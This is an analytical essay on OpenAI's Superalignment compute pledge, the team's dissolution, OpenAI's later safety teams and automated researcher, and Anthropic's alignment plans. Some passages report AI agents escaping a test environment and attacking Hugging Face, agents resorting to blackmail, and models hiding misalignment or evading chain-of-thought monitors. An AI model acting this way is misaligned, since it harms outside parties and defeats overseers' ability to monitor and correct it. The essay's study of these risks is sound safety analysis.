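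Researchers at OpenAI could also request extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, for new projects between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, although the team's total use was still far below the pledge. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish its study of weak-to-strong generalization.

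McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so his article gives only one side. His sources were anonymous, and anyone close to a team that had lost an internal contest for resources might be biased in its favor. But they stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it. Leike confirmed under his own name that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, but he didn't say how much it had received.

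In April 2026, the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into Altman's trustworthiness, which Semafor summarized in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware.

What this percentage amounts to also depends on the total it refers to. If that is all the compute OpenAI was running at the end of 2023, the team had the equivalent of 1,000 or 2,000 H100s. If it is the spring 2024 fleet, which was perhaps twice as large, the team had 2,000 to 4,000. Twenty percent of the end-2023 fleet would have been 20,000, and even the less generous reading of the pledge, 5 percent a year, would have required about 5,000. The reported figure fits only the slowest schedule that Kahn's source could imagine,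 with nearly all the compute left until the fourth year.

For a team of about 25 people, 1,000 or more H100s is still a lot of hardware, at least 40 each. A fifth of the fleet would have been 800 each. So small a team plausibly could not have used that many at once, and Leike had never claimed it would. But this cannot explain why managers refused requests from a team that was using so little.

### From the board crisis to the team's end

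On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire Altman, and the board chose him to deliver the news. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. OpenAI rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board along with several other directors involved in the firing.

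Sutskever remained an employee but never came back to work. According to some reports, he led the Superalignment team remotely with Leike, but Kahn's sources denied this, saying that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it. The team had lost one of its two leaders and, according to the same sources, the only member with enough political influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

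Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the crisis. Another disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. These accounts could both be true if an early shortage became more severe, but they suggest different causes. If managers were already refusing the team's requests while its co-leader was chief scientist and sat on the board, losing him cannot have caused the original shortage.

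In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He did not complain about the pledge in his public message, and wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned within days and criticized the company in posts on X on May 17, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

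Leike also said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research was becoming harder and harder to do. In the posts that *Fortune* quoted, he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent pledge. He ended by asking his former colleagues to change the company's culture and to act with the seriousness that AGI required.

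Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. The company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them to other groups. They could still do alignment research there, but no team now had the four-year goal as its main job, and both people who had announced the goal had left the company.

### What OpenAI has said since

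Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X. They thanked him for his work and agreed that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they emphasized testing models then in development much more than theoretical methods for making future models safe. They called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn does not report any response about the missing compute.

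In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its 20 percent compute commitment, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to AI safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI also told the senators that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to one team.

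Altman repeated the point the next day, writing that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced his post.

OpenAI was partly right about its own history. The announcement had said that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same, even though he had every reason to want the compute for his own team. A small allocation to the Superalignment team therefore did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken the pledge. But the purpose of the compute had changed. In 2023 it was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI distinguished from its existing safety work. By 2024 it was for "safety", which could include testing the next version of ChatGPT or looking for misuse, and a company with a large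 consumer product has to do much of this work anyway.

Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, it would be a much larger promise, because a fifth of OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.04 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 0.38 at the end of 2025. But he presented it as something OpenAI had already said, so he may have meant only the original amount. Neither he nor Kwon explained how the company counted the compute or how much it had delivered in the first year.

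According to Tech Brew, Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is even less specific than his 2024 statement.

### Why the compute did not arrive

OpenAI's leaders may have doubted that the research was worth the chips. Leike himself said in 2023 that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and a manager dividing scarce chips could reasonably have preferred projects that were. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models also suggests such doubts, as does Altman's later remark about traditional AI safety, although he made it two years after the team closed. But one of Kahn's sources said the team had ambitious ideas it couldn't pursue for lack of compute. McGrew and Murati don't give their reasons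 in these accounts, so it is hard to know whether they turned down weak proposals or good ones.

Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, and the company's finances make that plausible. Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI. She wrote that OpenAI's revenue had closely followed its available compute since 2023, and that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster. In 2023, OpenAI had $2 billion in annualized revenue and 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. At that ratio, a fifth of the capacity corresponds to about $400 million in revenue a year. The chips clearly had other profitable uses, though giving them to alignment could have cost more or less than that, because much of the compute was for research and training and did not serve customers.

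No source in Kahn's investigation said how OpenAI used the chips it refused the team. They could have served ChatGPT users, trained a new model, or run experiments for capabilities researchers. Leike's phrase about shiny products best fits serving ChatGPT users, but a company that expects better models to bring in revenue has commercial reasons for all three. Commercial pressure is also hard to tell from a low opinion of the research from outside, because both lead a manager to refuse the request, and the same manager may have both in mind.

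The explanation that the team suffered from losing Sutskever has better direct evidence, since several people who knew the team described the effect. It explains why the compute shortage got worse in the winter of 2023–24, and probably why the team had so little success appealing refusals. But it can be the full explanation only if the one source who dated the trouble to the start was wrong. It would also mean that the company's public commitment depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues.

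The pledge's vague terms made it easy to refuse requests for compute, though they did not cause anyone to refuse. If OpenAI had promised 5 percent of its July 2023 compute in each quarter of the first year, Leike could have cited that figure in a budget meeting, and the board or a journalist could have asked whether he had received that much. Instead, he had to compete for chips project by project, under a pledge that could mean 20 percent that year or 1 percent. The vagueness seems to me the most important explanation, because the other pressures were predictable. Any AI company will have customers who want its chips, managers who disagree about research, and executives who leave.

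The four-year pledge runs until July 2027. If OpenAI counts all safety work and measures it against the compute it had secured in 2023, it could meet the pledge with a small fraction of the compute it has now, and may already have done so, though this would not help the 25 people who needed the compute in 2024.

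## OpenAI after the Superalignment team

After May 2024, OpenAI had no team whose main job was to build an automated alignment researcher. Some of the people who had worked on one continued elsewhere in the company, and many others left. In October 2025, OpenAI announced the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher, which could work on alignment among other things.

### Who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, meaning ways to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He was publicly critical of the company by then, and his estimate covers a somewhat different group from the Superalignment team, which still had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it.

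The researchers who left OpenAI included John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had written the 2022 statement of its plan with Leike, so all three of the statement's authors had now gone. Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong generalization study, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, first author of the work on solutions that a smaller model could check, had also left.

Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Some prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought fears about AGI were overblown, and anyone who agrees will consider the departures less serious.

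According to Kokotajlo, some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The research therefore continued, but with fewer people and no shared deadline.

### What the later teams were for

Within two weeks of closing the team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's job was to recommend critical safety and security decisions for all of the company's projects. It was an oversight body and did not replace the team's researchers.

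OpenAI created a team called Mission Alignment in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team explained the mission to employees and the public, and Data Phoenix adds that it was supposed to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI may have lost an internal critic when it disbanded the team, but despite its name, the team had not been trying to automate alignment research.

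A third group, Preparedness, assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Such a team can warn a company that a model has become dangerous, whereas Superalignment was supposed to work out how to make the model safe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The disagreement is largely about whether the senior staff who now divide the work by subject still form a team.

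The Next Web warned that no single team would have the whole picture. It also gave the argument for the change, that people who work close to the models may act on a warning that a central office would only record. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help develop more capable successors.

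### Safety becomes part of research

In March 2026, Altman told staff that he would stop overseeing safety and security directly to concentrate on raising capital and building data centers, according to a report in The Information relayed by Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over the safety teams, and Brockman took over security.

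In July Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In an explanation to staff quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to influence model and product decisions earlier. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam, ethics head Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left that year.

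The Next Web reported that critics of the merger argued a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to delay a product. The merger has one clear advantage for automated alignment research, because the people doing it need early access to the newest models. But it also means that Chen oversees both the safety team and the teams it competes with for compute.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, described how that competition worked in early 2026. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to ask top executives for computing "credits", and those not working on language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left after the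 company's leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff.

Chen rejected this account. He said that long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's compute, and that the company had never been more confident in its "roadmap towards an automated researcher". The complaints show that individual projects still depended on executives' approval, as the Superalignment team's had. Most alignment research concerns language models, so the complaints aren't evidence that it lacked resources.

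### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set the company two goals in October 2025. By September 2026 it should have an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 one that could do much more of a researcher's job. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress toward the second.

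OpenAI describes the full researcher as a system that works under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Leike had meant his team's automated researcher to speed up alignment more than capabilities. OpenAI's new goal covers both kinds of research, so reaching it would not by itself speed up one more than the other.

The dates are also later than Leike planned. On his schedule, the team would have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher by mid-2026 and solved superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. OpenAI's intern arrived about two months after the first date, but it is much more modest than the system Leike wanted, which would have taken over at least 99 percent of the tasks in alignment research. The full AI researcher is due eight months after the second date.

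### How OpenAI measures its research intern

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system could meet this definition by completing some of these longer tasks, even if it failed at many others. OpenAI says its own measurements show that it reached the goal, but it does not say what success rate would count as reaching it.

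OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the tasks its researchers gave them, and it groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This is sensible for coding, where a program usually works or doesn't, but it probably excludes much of the conceptual alignment research that Carlsmith thought people could assess only by argument. A rising success rate is therefore weaker evidence that agents are getting better at alignment research than that they are getting better at engineering.

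People often had to step in. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Two months later, a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gave figures for tasks that agents finished on their own:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
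|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement, though the agents still failed to complete nearly two-thirds of the longer tasks without help. Some of the change may come from researchers giving agents different work as the models improved. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that researchers found weaknesses in the agents' research judgment and experiment planning, and that work that looked finished could need substantial correction.

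The most widely quoted figure measures how long OpenAI's agents run. In mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds. eWeek more accurately calls it a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents.

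OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits. It warns that measures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that faster coding may only shift the bottleneck to compute or to work that agents can't yet do. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. All the figures come from OpenAI, which counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

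### What the agents do for alignment

OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because it could help solve alignment, and that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Such a system could do this work, but OpenAI does not reserve any of the agents' labor for alignment in either *Research acceleration* report, or say how much of it currently goes there. OpenAI has separately described shifting 5 to 10 percent of its compute toward safety.

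The closest evidence is what OpenAI's staff said about its agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November report, the agents were by then doing 5.7 agent-workdays of work a day for each researcher. Yet safety researchers said that people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's most capable models, and that AI had helped implement them. Some specialists who worked on the models' initial training, however, had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Many alignment experiments also require environments for training and evaluating models, which agents succeeded in building only 29 percent of the time.

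The number of weeks OpenAI's human researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, by the company's count. This was the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Some of it came from new hires and the rest from existing staff who changed fields. The growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI seems to have moved people to safety when it saw a reason to, but the size of the group is unclear without the starting figure.

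Research teams at OpenAI can now be short of access to agents, as well as of compute and staff. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. By October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost an outside customer $2,400, and one in ten researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI has not published a breakdown showing whether alignment researchers are among the heavy users.

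On August 7, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure systems because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning workloads analyzed in the September report, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

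OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It described researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, but did not say that alignment research had received any of the freed compute. Restricting one powerful model can make research safer, but the compute this frees will go to alignment only if someone allocates it there.

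Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gives a reason OpenAI might resist a fixed division. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day as the September report, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made the first AI assistants possible, and methods of monitoring a model's reasoning, which depended on models that reason in words. If he is right, it is hard to say which research should count toward a safety share. But this also makes it easy for a company to describe ordinary capabilities research as a contribution to safety.

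Pachocki says that OpenAI must focus its increasingly automated research on new alignment and monitoring methods. He also says the company chose not to train its models specifically to be better at mathematics research, because it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. This reasoning groups the two goals together, but OpenAI could make rapid progress on recursive self-improvement without making much on automated alignment research.

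### OpenAI's current alignment research

The essay also describes what OpenAI's alignment researchers now do. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether a model tries to do what someone asks) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when instructions are unclear or conflict). He considers value alignment more important in the long term and describes two main ways of training for it.

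In the first method, graders, usually AI systems, compare a model's actions with a written set of principles and reward it accordingly during reinforcement learning. This works well in ordinary cases but can fail in situations that training did not cover. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but acted outside their task and against the spirit of their training in other ways. The second method builds on what a model learned in its initial training, for instance by adding texts that encourage aligned behavior. It can fail when developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, because the model can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

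Pachocki says OpenAI has made progress with these methods and GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI still has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, a difficulty Leike also had in 2023. Pachocki doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks the ability to test alignment methods may for now be even more important than the methods themselves.

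OpenAI's main bet for testing has been chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI tries to reward only the results and not the steps, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Monitors can then read the steps for signs of trouble. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

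- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own chains of thought.
- Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning at all.

OpenAI is working on monitors that can also examine a model's internal activity. In October it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which it says describes layered monitoring that lets staff intervene before an incident escalates. Much of this resembles the validation half of the Superalignment plan, though it applies to models already in use.

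The company has also given outsiders more access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this; METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations; and Goodfire will analyze models during training. The assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each needs.

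This is close to the independent checking that Leike wanted in 2023. OpenAI was under political pressure at the time. It had agreed to independent assessments in a White House accord, and California sued it over its safety record the same week. None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI divides compute or AI labor between alignment and capabilities.

OpenAI supports some alignment research by people it does not employ. It made $10 million in grants in 2023. According to The Next Web, it launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 that invites external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. The fellowship does not guarantee them any share of OpenAI's AI labor.

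### Pachocki's arguments for slowing and for continuing

Pachocki expects AI progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and writes that the next few years are likely to bring advances at least as large as those since 2023. He is concerned that nobody is ready for them, because alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence, and developers are losing their best means of checking whether it does. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

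Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory conditions for further development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. In a second essay, on November 22, he proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and Altman endorsed limits based on it a week later. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements in reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

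He gives two reasons for continuing despite all this. The first is that he believes no company will stay at the frontier without RSI, so OpenAI concentrates on it. He stresses, however, that greatly accelerating AI research may be the wrong choice for the field as a whole. Any developer could give the same reason, and if they all act on it, the field will accelerate even if its members would prefer otherwise. This is presumably why he asks for coordination as well as restraint by individual companies.

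His other reason is defense, which he calls the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and he expects some agents to pursue their own aims or go beyond their operators' harmful instructions. AI might also help someone engineer a pathogen. People will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection.

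Kahn calls this argument circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. It isn't circular if someone else will build dangerous systems anyway, but it then also depends on the defensive system arriving in time and being aligned. Pachocki's own account of alignment and monitoring gives reason to doubt that the system would be aligned. A smarter model that its developers can't reliably monitor may add to the threat it was meant to counter, and rival companies may take it as a reason to build faster.

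Pachocki says the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He also describes a narrow window in which to use the best available models to improve the security of critical systems. That work does not require a smarter model, so it supports using existing AI for defense more than training the next model quickly. The case for speed depends on threats that today's models cannot handle, and a company would need good evidence that the new model was aligned before relying on it against those threats.

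## Anthropic's plan and its commitments

Anthropic's plan is spread across the company's own documents and essays that its researchers publish under their own names, whereas OpenAI presented its Superalignment plan in a single announcement. The company and these researchers both expect AI to help with alignment research. The essays explain how in far more detail, but only the company's documents can commit it to anything.

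### What the company has said

Anthropic published its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), four months before OpenAI announced its team. The company thought AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well.

Anthropic had two jobs in mind for AI, the first of which was supervision. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doubted that human feedback would be enough for advanced models, and it believed the only solution was for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. It already had a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, so training needs fewer human ratings.

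Anthropic said very little about the second job, alignment research itself. It wrote that making models more honest and more willing to accept correction generally allows them to assist with alignment research. It did not say which research the models would do, when they would start, or what evidence would justify trusting their results.

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would be and did not want to plan for only one level of difficulty. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and help stop others from building one. Automated alignment researchers would presumably help most in the intermediate scenario. Anthropic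 said it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

### What its researchers want to hand over

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI, and largely resumed his old project. He describes his team's work as researching how to align an automated alignment researcher, using scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and better defenses against users who try to bypass models' safety training. A few months after the move, he told TIME that he expected smaller, trusted models to do more and more of the work of aligning larger ones.

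That September, Sam Bowman, who led another safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024). It was his own best guess at what Anthropic or a similar company would have to achieve, and he did not present it as company policy. In the first of its three stages, the company keeps up with the frontier of AI capabilities while its researchers work out how to align the first AI powerful enough to transform society. They also build safeguards meant to work even if that AI tries to cause harm. He called the second stage "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". By the third, automated systems do the remaining safety research.

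Bowman therefore tied the handover to a level of AI capability rather than a date. Much of the evidence supporting the handover would be that the safeguards work on a hostile model. This is easier to test than a model's intentions, because researchers can attack their own safeguards and see whether they hold. One critic replied that such safeguards will fail against a sufficiently capable AI, and doubted that an AI restricted enough to be harmless could do work that requires much intelligence. Another reader thought the checklist covered what had to go right but not how to solve alignment.

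By January 2026, Leike thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of the research code, whereas a year earlier people still wrote most of it by hand. Claude could run standard experiments with little help, and it did most of the work of reading transcripts, the records of what a model does during a test. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. These are all Anthropic's own observations.

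Leike's evidence that the models are becoming trustworthy comes mainly from automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and it tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Fairly simple changes to training had essentially eliminated one serious problem, in which models working as agents resorted to acts such as blackmail. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period.

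Leike calls the audits very imperfect. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, though he thinks this explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

Leike still wants a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust more than themselves. But the part of the job he most wanted to automate in 2023, deciding which research is worth doing, remains difficult. He calls this a fuzzy task, meaning one with no reliable way to score the answer. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and Leike says the team doesn't really know why.

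He suggests several ways around this. Researchers can give AI the problems where a number measures success, such as PGR in weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic has since done this. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, for example, one Claude model corrected alignment failures in a stronger one. Researchers could also train models on examples of good judgment, or let them try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those many times.

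Leike argues that even if all this fails, automating the engineering would let people do far more research, because judgment currently takes up only a very small fraction of their time. This is probably true, but automating the engineering would not give alignment an advantage over capabilities. That advantage was his reason in 2023 for wanting to automate the decisions.

A reader commenting on the essay saw a weakness in relying on a few similar models. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. If so, ten replications that agree may provide little more evidence than one. The reader added that research involves small judgments throughout, such as what to plot and which pattern to report, so people cannot isolate the fuzzy part and check only that.

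### How hard alignment remains

Leike accepts that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. He considers aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem, and wants to leave it to an automated researcher of about human level, whose work people can follow. He argues that if people can solve the problem, such a researcher will be able to as well. He sets no date for the handover, but warns that recursive self-improvement has begun and may leave little time.

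Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger was more worried by much the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), which he adapted from an internal Anthropic document, he agreed that most current models are pretty well aligned. But he thought this revealed little about later models, because the misaligned behavior found so far was easy to detect. Models openly wrote out their bad reasoning, and researchers could provoke the behavior with invented scenarios.

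Hubinger expects later models to hide misalignment better, partly because training draws out characters that a model has learned to imitate. A weak model does best by imitating fictional AIs, but a stronger one may do better by imitating its prediction of how a real superintelligence would act. A malign character of that sort would be much harder to detect.

Hubinger is most concerned about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. This training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and enough of it may produce a model with lasting goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed its goals, and further training would not correct them because its behavior would already look good. In early 2024, he put the chance of this becoming catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent. Almost two years later, he still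 considered it the most worrying possibility and thought companies had not yet done enough of this training to find out whether it would happen.

Hubinger calls having AI do the research on these problems "a very good plan", but gives four reasons why people must also work on them now:

- When the hard problems arrive, alignment research will probably still need a lot of human work.
- Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems.
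- People who have not worked on the problems will not know what to automate, or how well the AI is doing.
- A race between companies may not leave the AI enough time.

The most serious difficulty for Leike's argument is that the automated researcher must be aligned first. Research is also a long task, so training a model to pursue a project for weeks could have some of the effects Hubinger fears, though a researcher needs money and influence less than a business does. According to a 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment science blog, people who can't tell whether their models are misaligned will at best lose the benefit of their best tools because they can't trust them, and at worst trust them and miss the sabotage.

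Hubinger therefore wants Anthropic to focus on automating the research that the hard problems require, such as interpretability and the study of how models generalize. He also supports AI control as a second line of defense that buys time. Control is a set of methods for getting useful work from a model that might be misaligned while making sabotage difficult.

### Why the plan needs a company at the frontier

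Anthropic is one of the competitors that could leave too little time. In 2023 it justified this by arguing that safety research needs the most capable models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers also have to learn how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, experimenting on them may be the only way to prove it. Anthropic said access to another company's product isn't enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require building the models in-house. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society.

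Anthropic did not discuss money in 2023, but it did predict that the compute used to train the largest models might grow a thousandfold in five years. Keeping up with that growth requires a great deal of investment or revenue, and both are easier to get if a company's products are close to the best. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

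The strongest objection to the plan is that Anthropic's revenue finances the race to build more capable AI. Each Claude model helps pay for a more capable one, and rivals have to respond. The plan needs automated alignment research to succeed before anyone builds much more dangerous AI, but a safety-minded company that competes at the frontier may cause such AI to be built sooner.

Anthropic recognized this danger in *Core views*, saying it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems. Anthropic had shown some restraint with the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public systems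 had narrowed.

Others doubted that the restraint would last. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objected that the company had not discussed incentives, even though its founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also wanted to know how its actions would affect other AI companies. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

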